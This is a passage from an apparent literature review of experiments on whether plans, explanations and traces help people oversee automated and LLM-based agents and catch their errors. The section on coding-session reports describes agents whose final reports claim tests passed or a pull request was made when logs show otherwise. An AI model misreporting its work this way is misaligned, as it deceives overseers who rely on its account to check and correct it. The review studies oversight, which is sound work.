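The levels don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the plan and its projected outcome, though Bhaskara points out that nobody had tested this by 2017. The 2014 report also predicts that more information will increase workload by giving the operator more to read, unless the agent does some of the operator's calculations. It does not predict that trust will rise, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

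### An experiment in which people rejected more bad plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to direct several types of unmanned vehicle. Each person completed eight missions with the agent's plan alone, eight with reasons added, and eight with both reasons and uncertainty added. The reasons covered factors such as speed and sensor coverage, and appeared as both text and a wheel-shaped diagram. A typical statement of uncertainty was that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

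The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because it conflicted with outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Participants received this information in messages mixed with irrelevant ones, so they had to notice the conflict themselves.

| Information shown | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | All correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
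| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The acceptance and rejection rates come from Bhaskara, which reports the first row only as differences from the second. The last column is calculated from these rates. Accepting every plan would have been correct 62.5% of the time, and people who saw only the plan did little better.

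Reasons significantly improved people's decisions both to accept good plans and to reject bad ones. Adding information about uncertainty significantly improved only the rejection of bad plans, without making people reject more good ones. A rough calculation from the averages puts sensitivity, the ability to tell good plans from bad ones, at 0.8 with the plan alone, 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty as well. The extra information therefore seems to have improved people's judgement, and not just made them more suspicious.

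The rates for bad plans come from only three missions per person at each level, so the 14-point gain from adding uncertainty amounts to less than half an extra rejection per person. Even with the fullest display, people accepted almost one in five bad plans.

People did not report more workload or take longer to decide when they had more information. They trusted the agent's decisions more when they saw its reasons and uncertainty than when they saw only the plan, although the agent was wrong equally often in both cases. Their trust in the agent's analysis of information did not change.

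*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar agent that helped people defend a base. Tatasciore and colleagues later reported that more information again led to more accurate decisions without increasing decision time or workload. Bhaskara reports, from an early account of this research, that people accepted good plans most often when they saw projected outcomes and uncertainty as well as reasons. That account did not include significance tests and gives less information on whether people rejected bad plans. People also found the interface least usable when it showed uncertainty.

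### When more information makes people more willing to agree

Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency Improves the Accuracy of Automation Use*, collected far more decisions from each person, with 131 students completing 200 missions each. Students could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. On each mission they had 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. They also had to allow for conditions such as rain and weight each factor by its stated importance. The agent recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time.

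With less information, people saw the recommendation and how much importance the agent gave each factor. With more, they also saw which vehicle the agent rated better on each factor, and bar charts of its calculations. The charts showed the errors behind wrong recommendations. If the agent had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the bar. The researchers also put harmless errors in 10% of the good recommendations, so that people couldn't just reject a plan whenever they spotted a mistake.

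| Average per person | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference was significant except the one in correct rejections. Over 100 missions, the charts led people to accept about four more of the 75 good recommendations, but people still accepted about seven of the 25 bad ones. One of the paper's tables swaps the two acceptance rates.

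People became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones (sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15), but they also became more willing to agree with the agent, which cancelled out almost all of the benefit for bad plans. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that correct rejections would have risen by about five percentage points instead of one if people's willingness to agree had stayed the same.

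The practice missions also suggest that the agent's advice mainly saved time when it came without its calculations. People working alone in these missions chose the right vehicle 83% of the time. With the agent's advice, they were right about 83% of the time using the less informative display and about 87% using the charts. The comparison is imperfect because there were only 20 practice missions and everyone did them first.

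Two earlier experiments by members of the same research group also found that people with more information became more inclined to agree, and that most of the gain came from accepting good advice. In a separate experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people with more information rejected fewer bad recommendations and became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. An explanation can apparently make a recommendation look well supported to people who don't check it.

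The results may differ from those of the Mercado experiment partly because the agents were wrong at different rates. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) told people how reliable the agent was before each set of missions. More information helped people reject bad advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may not examine the information closely when they expect the agent to be right. This fits the difference between the experiments, since Mercado's agent was right 62.5% of the time and the agent in the 2024 experiment was right 75% of the time, though the tasks and displays also differed. If the suggestion is correct, reasons help people find errors least when a planner is usually right, and people are most likely to use such planners.

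### Uncertainty about the fog or confidence in the plan

The kind of uncertainty an agent reports may also matter. Mercado's agent named the source of its uncertainty, such as the effect of fog. Tatasciore and colleagues tested a more general statement in their 2024 experiment. About half of the participants were told on each mission whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained beforehand that these labels meant 90% and 60% confident, and the agent was right at exactly those rates.

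Showing the agent's confidence level did not improve decisions overall, although people clearly used it. They rejected 74% of bad recommendations when the agent was somewhat confident, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted fewer good ones, 87% compared with 91%. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones did not change significantly. People could use a general confidence level to judge how suspicious to be, but not where to look for problems, and it didn't help them use the bar charts more effectively.

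An operator can check a statement about fog against the weather report. That might explain why information about uncertainty helped operators reject bad plans in one experiment but not the other, though none of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of uncertainty.

### When one more detail makes things worse

Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2016) in which adding one detail to an agent's reasons seems to have undone their benefit. People guided a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering radio messages, and an agent sometimes recommended a change of route. One group read only the recommendation, another also read the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third was also told how long ago the agent had received that information.

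People who saw the recommendation and the reason for it accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than people who saw the recommendation alone or people who also saw the age of the report. Incorrect rejections did not differ between the groups. A report's age can matter, since fog may have cleared, but the researchers thought this detail made the situation more ambiguous.

Trust ratings showed nearly the opposite pattern. They were lowest in the group that saw only the reason, which accepted the fewest bad recommendations, and highest in the group that also saw the report's age. Trust did not differ significantly overall, though the dip in the middle was narrowly significant (p = .046).

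The evidence of overload is weaker in an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues (2016), which Bhaskara also reviews. People watched a simulated robot travel with a squad of soldiers. The researchers paused the simulation to ask about the robot's status, its reasoning and the outcome it expected. People answered questions about the expected outcome significantly better when they saw reasons and projections than when they saw only reasons or only the robot's status. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were not significantly better than with any other display. Bhaskara takes this as a sign of too much information, but scores were also not significantly worse than with the same display without uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that adding uncertainty did harm.

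Letting operators choose how much information they see does not seem to help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose were no more accurate than people with a fixed display.

Reviews of the wider literature don't settle how large the average benefit is. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a meta-analysis and a systematic review as evidence that more information can improve decisions without making them slower or harder: Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, and van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. But Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi of the University of Toronto combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that more information improves performance on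 average. As in the tank experiment, there may be benefits in particular situations that don't show up in an average.

### Why workload did not rise

Contrary to prediction, more information mostly did not increase workload. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays in the experiments by Mercado, Selkowitz and Wright, and they fell slightly in the 2024 experiment. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) similarly conclude in *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that more information can help without adding workload. Decision times usually did not rise either, although people in an earlier route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues (2015) spent longer at each checkpoint when they were given reasons.

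One explanation is that a good display spares the operator some calculation. The bar charts in the 2024 experiment let people read the agent's result and check that it had counted everything, whereas without them people had to adjust each vehicle's scores for the weather themselves. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this exception to their own prediction.

People may also have worked less because they checked less. Someone who agrees as soon as they see a convincing chart will be quick and report little effort, but low workload is a benefit only if people still catch the bad plans. The 2024 results fit both explanations, since people became faster, more sensitive and more willing to agree. A record of where people looked would help to separate the two.

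The tasks were also simpler than real supervision. Participants in the 2024 experiment had no other tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that operators in the field handle more complex information and several tasks at once. Participants in the convoy experiment had other tasks, and their workload ratings still did not rise significantly.

### Clues that the advice is wrong

In the vehicle experiments, people could catch a bad plan only by comparing the agent's reasoning with other information. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) made this easier in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* by putting a clue in the explanation. Seventeen people directed a simulated self-driving car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction the car stopped, and an agent recommended a direction and explained why. A small map showed the car and its destination but not the obstacles blocking some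 streets, so people had a reason to rely on the agent.

After the first task, 30% of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers told people that the agent had made a mistake if its explanation cited an irrelevant feature, such as the time of day or the radio station. For example, the agent might recommend turning left because it was nearly noon. People only had to notice the irrelevant feature and choose another direction.

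Each explanation was a sentence, a decision tree with the relevant parts highlighted, or a heat map highlighting objects in the scene. Every participant completed two practice tasks and then nine more, using all three forms and switching after each task. The researchers made all the explanations themselves in advance, so no form was affected by the errors a real explanation program would make.

| | Sentence | Heat map | Decision tree |
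|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | Significantly less often than with heat maps | More often than with sentences | No significant difference reported from either |
| Average preference | First | Second | Third |

People preferred explanations written as sentences, which on average also helped them most, but preference was a poor guide to how much the other forms helped. People ranked heat maps significantly above decision trees, yet only heat maps were significantly worse than sentences at revealing bad advice.

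Individual participants' preferences were also a poor guide to which form of explanation they used best. Five of the 17 participants made the fewest mistakes with a heat map or decision tree, and Tambwekar and colleagues report that several people did worst with their favourite form. They conclude that agents should adapt their explanations to each user's performance as well as preference. That is a reasonable goal, but participants did only a few tasks with each form, so some would do best with an unusual form by chance. Retesting the same people would show whether these differences last.

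Sentences may also have an advantage only for this kind of clue. "It's nearly noon" is easy to recognise as irrelevant in a sentence and harder to find among the branches of a tree. It is unclear how a heat map of objects in a street would show the time of day. The experiment fairly tests how easily people notice a known warning sign in each form, but real planners seldom mark their own mistakes. A wrong recommendation to turn left would more often come with a sensible reason, such as a shorter route, and the operator would have to know that the street was blocked to reject it.

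## Does seeing more of an AI agent's plan help people find its errors?

An agent built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its own plans and account of what it has done, and either can contain mistakes that sound plausible. Seeing more of this text has not clearly helped people find an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary record of an agent's work with a redesigned version that added a checklist and highlighted the evidence. People caught the same number of wrong answers with both, but those who missed an error were more confident with the redesigned version.

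People can check an AI agent's work by reading its plan before it acts or its trace afterwards. The plan lists what the agent intends to do. The trace lists what it did, such as the pages it opened and the buttons it clicked, often with reasons and screenshots. Someone who spots a bad plan can stop the agent before it does any harm, but the agent may still carry out a good plan badly. A trace can reveal mistakes in execution, but it is usually much longer than a plan, and by then the agent may have already spent money or sent a message.

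### Plausible plans that would fail

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to supervise an agent in six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card and booking a flight. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared. The agent's plans had numbered main steps with up to two levels of detail beneath them. Three of the six plans were faulty.

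A fault could be hard to see even with every step on the screen. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, as the researchers explained in a tutorial, so when a step described two actions, the agent might leave one out. For example, one task was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 US dollars. A main step that combined the two transactions would look sensible, but the agent might carry out only one of them.

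Some participants could edit the plan before the agent used it, some could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. All said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result. The researchers counted trust as well calibrated if people trusted a plan with the highest quality score or distrusted one with a lower score.

Getting involved at either stage did not make people's trust better calibrated. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement helped people fix some faulty plans and actions, but it was mentally demanding and lowered their confidence in their decisions. In some tasks, it also made the plans worse.

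People who can edit a plan have a good reason to read it closely, so these results suggest that seeing a step-by-step plan is not enough for people to find its faults. But the researchers varied what people could do with the plan, not its level of detail, so the results don't show whether a shorter or longer plan would have been easier to judge.

### An explanation that gave away the answer

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) added explanations to plans. They asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. Some plans came from Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches for a valid sequence of actions, and were always correct. Others came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and were correct half the time.

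People judged GPT-4o's plans correctly about 76% of the time without an explanation and 88% with one (p = .020). Explanations did not significantly change trust. At first sight, this is the opposite of the outcome people worry about, in which detail makes people trust a planner more without helping them find its errors.

However, the explanations told people whether the plan was correct before they accepted or rejected it. A typical one said that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a particular ball to another room. When people judged GPT-4o's plans without explanations, they had to decide before they learned whether the plan was correct. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether people will use an answer they have been given. Even with the explanations, about one in eight judgements was wrong.

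The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand. A real agent would have to find the fault in its own plan before it could write such an explanation, and if it could do that reliably, it could often avoid showing the faulty plan.

Before learning whether each plan was correct, people rated their trust in Fast Downward at an average of 5.68 out of 7 and their trust in GPT-4o at 3.97. They therefore put more trust in the planner that was right more often. Explaining why a plan failed left their trust about the same, which is reasonable because such an explanation gives people no reason to trust a planner that fails half of the time. When people could instead have GPT-4o revise its plan, they judged the result slightly less accurately and trusted the planner slightly more, though neither difference was significant.

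### Prompts that make people question a plan

If people accept plausible plans too readily, questions about the plan might help more than extra detail. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, including analysing app reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. GPT-4o had already written a short plan for each task and a draft based on it, and everyone saw the same plans and drafts.

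Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had an incorrect step, one left out an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps. The researchers also list steps in the wrong order as a type of error, but none of the five tasks included this type.

After an initial look at the plan and draft, each group did something different:

- One group chose at least one step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it.
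- Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group answered both kinds of question.
- The control group clicked a "Proceed" button.

Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error or correctly found no problem.

The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and missed the fewest errors, but it did significantly better only than the group that answered what-if questions (p = .04 for accuracy and p = .008 for missed errors). No group did significantly better than the control group. The results do not establish that looking for assumptions helps, because the what-if questions may have made people do worse.

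When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the accuracy ranking of the four groups reversed exactly. The group that looked for assumptions became the least accurate, and significantly worse than the control group (p = .002). The adjusted analysis also suggests that people were more accurate on tasks with errors, whereas in the raw scores they were less accurate on those tasks. Accidentally swapping accurate and inaccurate feedback in the analysis would explain both reversals, but Ghosh and colleagues treat the adjusted results as genuine. Until they clear this up, the experiment gives little guidance on whether to use the assumptions prompt.

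People's ratings again did not match their performance. They rated the two kinds of question together as more helpful than either kind alone, but answering both did not significantly improve their feedback. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .39).

The researchers also watched 12 other people do some of the tasks while thinking aloud. Four read the plan first, five concentrated on the draft, and three looked at the plan only when they needed it. The questions led some people to examine steps they had skipped. Skipping is a practical problem for any detailed plan, because many people will go straight to the finished result once it is available.

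### Why a list of steps is necessary but too long

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people who return to an agent after it has done some work. Their agent browses the web and runs code through an interface called Magentic-UI, which shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once, as people might if they had other things to do while an agent worked. They could change the plan, take over the browser and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

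| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six attempts, the agent failed to find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it instead. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the unsuccessful pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items when it had added only two to the cart, and the participant believed the log.

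People need to see individual actions to catch mistakes like these. A summary stating that the agent looked up the prices and calculated the savings would hide the estimate. But nine of the 12 participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to understand. An important action can be hard to find among routine clicks and searches.

The second study tested three shorter displays, with the full trace still available beside them. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A written summary justified the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A checklist showed the requirements the answer had to meet and assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family wanted no guest tickets.

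Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged answers the agent had produced with GPT-4o. Each person saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each display. They could also reply that there was not enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The counts below come from the percentages in the paper.

| | Flowchart | Written summary | Checklist |
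|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per task | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Participants were most accurate with the checklist, but each display came with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier to judge. With only 23 judgements of wrong answers per display, the difference could also be due to chance.

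People's comments help explain why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible sequence of steps shows that the agent took a suitable approach, but the agent may still have misread a page or missed a price.

With the checklist, by contrast, people could see what the answer needed to satisfy but found it harder to follow how the agent had reached it. They went back to the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the written summary.

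Participants' rankings show the same tension. The full trace had the worst average ranking for overall preference. But the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking gave it the best average ranking.

Even a full trace mostly covers what the agent did. Several participants also wanted to know which alternatives it had passed over and what it had looked for and failed to find. For example, someone comparing prices may need to know that the agent never opened the cheapest shop's website.

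### The same errors, with more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had met it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot, with the evidence highlighted. The comparison display had the same trace and screenshots without these aids.

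Twelve new participants from a large technology company each judged four answers with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. The agent now used GPT-5, then one of the best models available. Participants could search the web themselves and had about five minutes for each task.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
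| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

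The separate counts for wrong and right answers can be calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting two more right answers, which reduced false alarms (right answers judged wrong) from two to none.

With the redesigned display, people's confidence also became a worse guide to whether the answers they accepted were right. People who saw the ordinary trace were more confident when they accepted right answers (5.05) than wrong ones (3.64), so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have given them a good chance of finding the mistakes they had missed. Rechecking would have helped much less with the redesigned display, because people were about equally confident in the right and wrong answers they accepted (4.71 and 4.82).

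Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence, though they did not test a version without them. They added the ticks and highlights by hand, but based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, that requirement still got a green tick, so a mistake could look as if it had passed a check.

People also tended to check what was easy to check. They redid calculations or compared screenshots with the text, then missed a mistake elsewhere. A correct sum is reassuring even if the agent has put the wrong price into it. The redesigned display made such checks quicker, so it may have reassured people more without directing them to the error.

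Many participants also did the tasks themselves in the browser. The researchers think this may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays, because people who worked out the answer themselves had less need for either display. People might not make that effort in everyday use, particularly when little depends on the answer.

These results are uncertain because the experiment had only 12 participants. The standardised effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with the redesign making people moderately worse or much better. The interval for the time taken to catch a wrong answer also includes no difference. The rise in confidence among people who missed errors was large (0.85), but its interval (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero, and it is one of several comparisons. The experiment gives designers a good reason to measure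 confidence and accuracy separately, but it needs repeating with more people.

### Reports that drift back to the plan

The redesigned display relied on the agent's account being accurate. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans and final reports with logs of their actions, which the surrounding software records automatically. The study covered 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, about 83% of which used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

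The average report mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions. Such low coverage limits what a reader can check, though a report that listed all 59 actions in a typical session would be as long as the log. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, it scored about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. Low coverage was also a poor predictor of whether developers would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions when they did.

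The study's more surprising result is about which record the reports resemble. The researchers sorted the actions in all three records into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then compared the order of the actions with a "repair" score:

repair = (*m*plan − *m*log) ÷ *n*.

Here *n* is the number of actions in the report, *m*plan is the length of the longest sequence of actions the report shares with the plan, and *m*log is the same for the log. The shared actions must be in the same order but need not be consecutive. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

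Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It reads the file and changes it, but then reads it again instead of running the tests. It still reports that it followed the plan. The report matches all three planned actions but only two of the logged actions, so its repair score is (3 − 2) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

The median score was zero, so reports were not generally biased towards the plan. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of about 0.55). Some of this correlation may come from how the researchers measured it, because both departure from the plan and repair depend on the log. A log with few types of action will tend to match both the plan and the report poorly, whatever the agent writes. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report hardly changed the result, but it would not remove this problem.

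If the pattern is real, comparing an agent's plan with its final report is a weak check, because the two may agree even when the agent did something else. The log is better evidence, but people find it the hardest record to read.

Some reports contained claims that the log didn't support. According to one, all the tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another described a new pull request (a proposal to add code to a project), but the log contained no command that would have created one.

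The study cannot show how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching could not settle, then checked 99 of these judgements by hand. The model rated 67% of the claims as supported, but the hand check found support for only 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure. The 36% is not a general accuracy rate either, because the sample left out the claims that were easiest to match.

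### Does detail raise trust without improving detection?

The studies of language-model agents provide only limited evidence for this claim, partly because most of them tested something else.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, redesigned display | A checklist, highlights and links added to the same trace | Fits: confidence rose, but people caught no more errors |
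| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, shorter displays | The form of a summary shown beside the same trace | Weak evidence against: people caught most errors with the checklist, but on different tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | An explanation that included the correct verdict | Appears to contradict it, but the explanation gave away the answer |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Questions about the same plan | Did not vary detail |
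| He and colleagues | Whether people could edit the plan and correct actions | Did not vary detail |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Nothing, since no readers took part | Shows why an agent's account may mislead |

Even the most relevant result does not isolate the effect of detail, because both groups had the full trace and the redesigned display mainly made it easier to navigate. The researchers also measured people's confidence in their own judgements, which is related to trust in the agent but not the same, since someone can be very confident that an agent is wrong.

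The vehicle experiments varied the amount of information more directly. Trust rose with more information in both Tatasciore's 2024 experiment and Mercado's, but only Mercado's participants also rejected many more bad plans. More detail can therefore raise trust without helping people find errors, but sometimes it does help them.

A direct test would use the same finished tasks for everyone and randomly give people only the answer, a short summary or the full trace. Half of the answers would be wrong, and people would have to reject them and identify the mistakes. The test could also compare summaries based on the agent's own account with summaries based on an independent log. If only the log-based summaries helped people find errors, the source of the detail would matter more than the amount.

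### What the age of the models changes

OpenAI has since released more capable models than GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. This matters least in studies where the researchers controlled the errors. Ghosh and colleagues planted the errors in their writing plans, and Chen and colleagues arranged for half of GPT-4o's plans to be wrong. If a faulty plan looks realistic, readers face the same task in finding its errors whichever model produced it.

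The older models limit the other results more. A newer agent might not make the mistakes that GPT-3.5-turbo made in *Plan-Then-Execute*, or need a rule that turns each step into a single action. How often people caught errors in the browsing studies also depended on how obvious the agent's mistakes were. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to find.

People may also look less carefully when they expect an agent to be right, as Gegoff and colleagues suggested. In the test of the redesigned display, half of the answers were wrong, so participants had plenty of reason to search for mistakes, but they still missed 11 of 24. People who supervise a more reliable agent could miss a larger share of its errors, even if they encounter far fewer.

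The coding sessions are more recent and include 15 model versions, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not compare the versions, so their results don't show whether newer models write more accurate reports. Agents that work for longer will tend to produce longer logs, so a report of the same length would cover a smaller share of what they did.

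## Do explanations help people repair or improve a plan?

People can find a fault in a plan and still fail to correct it, like the three who noticed the browsing agent's estimated aquarium price. To repair a plan, a person needs to know how a change will affect the rest of it. For example, if someone told the delivery robot to put the parcel down at the fire door but forgot to tell it to pick the parcel up again, the robot would arrive at Room 12 without the parcel.

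Explaining the trade-offs of each change helped people reach better plans in two of the three tasks in the main experiment on this question. There is less evidence about repairing faulty plans, partly because some studies did not measure repairs. One tested whether people could name the cause of a robot's failure, and another asked people how well a planning tool had worked for them.

### What it would cost to add a goal

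Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, asked people to improve plans that had no faults. The planning problems had more goals than any plan could achieve. In one, a parent had one afternoon to drive children to their activities, do the shopping and help a grandmother with hers. Participants chose which goals to insist on, and a planner looked for a plan that achieved them. Participants could then change their choice and try again.

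Half of the participants could also ask why a plan left out a particular goal. They then learned what, if anything, they would have to give up to include it. If no plan could achieve all the goals they had chosen, they could ask which of those goals conflicted.

A program prepares these answers by finding every minimal conflict. This is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists as soon as the user drops any one of them. Suppose that *S* is the set of goals the current plan achieves, and the user asks about a missing goal *p*. The answer lists

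*C* \ {*p*}, for every minimal conflict *C* that contains *p* and whose other goals are all in *S*.

To add *p*, the user must give up at least one goal from each set on the list.

For example, suppose that the parent values the grandmother's shopping at 4 points, a child's music lesson at 3, a friend's lift to the sports centre at 3 and their own exercise at 1. The shopping conflicts with the lesson and, separately, with the lift. (The values and conflicts are invented.)

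| Goals in the plan | Points |
|---|---|
| Shopping and exercise | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Lesson and exercise | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Lift and exercise | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Lesson, lift and exercise | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |

A parent who starts with the most valuable goal gets the first plan. They ask why it leaves out the music lesson and learn that including it would mean giving up the shopping, which would lower the total to 4. They get the same answer about the lift. Either swap alone would lower the total, so someone who tried one at a time might stop there. But the two answers together show that the shopping rules out both of the other goals, and giving it up for both raises the total to 7. Starting with the most valuable goals was fairly common in the experiment. Participants mentioned it in 19% of their descriptions of how they had worked.

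These explanations are abstract because they leave out every action in the plan. But they include information about plans the planner did not choose, which a complete list of the chosen plan's actions would lack.

### Better plans in two tasks out of three

Eifler and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each task had 100 participants, 50 with explanations and 50 without. The researchers gave each goal a fixed number of points and paid a bonus of up to £2.50 for high totals. The planner did not use the points. A program that used them could have found the best plan by itself, but the points represented real preferences, which people may work out only when they see which goals conflict.

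Besides the family afternoon, participants planned package deliveries with limited fuel and a Mars rover's work with limited time and power. The table shows how strong the evidence was for a difference between the groups' average scores after 9, 18 and 30 minutes.

| Task | Possible goals | Minimal conflicts | 9 minutes | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family afternoon | 13 | 25 | p = .01 | p = .01 | p = .01 |
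| Package delivery | 15 | 37 | p = .46 | p = .01 | p = .01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | p = .16 | p = .65 | p = .88 |

People with explanations had a higher average throughout all three tasks. In the delivery task, both groups improved at a similar rate at first, but improvement slowed sooner for people without explanations. In the rover task, people without explanations had almost caught up by the end. The paper plots the averages but doesn't give their values, so the p-values are better evidence of whether explanations helped than of how much they helped.

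One of the researchers' exclusions probably favoured the explanations. They removed people who had access to explanations but never asked a question, about a quarter of those using the tool for the first time, and could not apply the same rule to the other group. If people who ignore a tool also put less effort into planning, removing them would raise the explanation group's average even if explanations did nothing. The results therefore apply to people who use explanations, and the benefit of just offering them may be smaller.

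An earlier version of the study, *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, had 40 participants for each task and found a similar pattern. The advantage of explanations was clearest in the family task. In the delivery task it appeared only after 12 minutes, and in the rover task it lasted only for the first 21 minutes. Neither paper states whether the larger study includes participants from the smaller one, so their results may not be independent.

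The earlier paper reports that many people left once they reached 60% of the maximum score, which earned the first level of bonus. People who asked more questions tended to make better plans, but the correlations (0.30 to 0.33) were not significant with only 20 people in each group.

It also shows what the explanations lacked. Thirteen people without explanations wanted to know what the rules of the task allowed, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, information that a list of conflicting goals would not include. Three people were unsure whether including a goal ruled out one or all of the other goals in a conflict. The paper's answer is "all", but this is true only in the sense that the goals can't all be achieved together. By the definition of a minimal conflict, giving up any one goal resolves it.

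The larger study suggests that experience with the tool helps when there are many conflicts. In the rover task, people who had used explanations in an earlier task did better than newcomers who also had explanations (p = .05 for the final averages). The advantage of explanations also looked larger among returning participants than among all participants, but it was not significant (p = .40).

### A full list or a conversation

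*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving this kind of explanation, using a harder family schedule with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. The best plan was worth 27 points and left out a drink with friends, one of the most valuable goals, so people who chose the most valuable goals first would again have missed the best plan.

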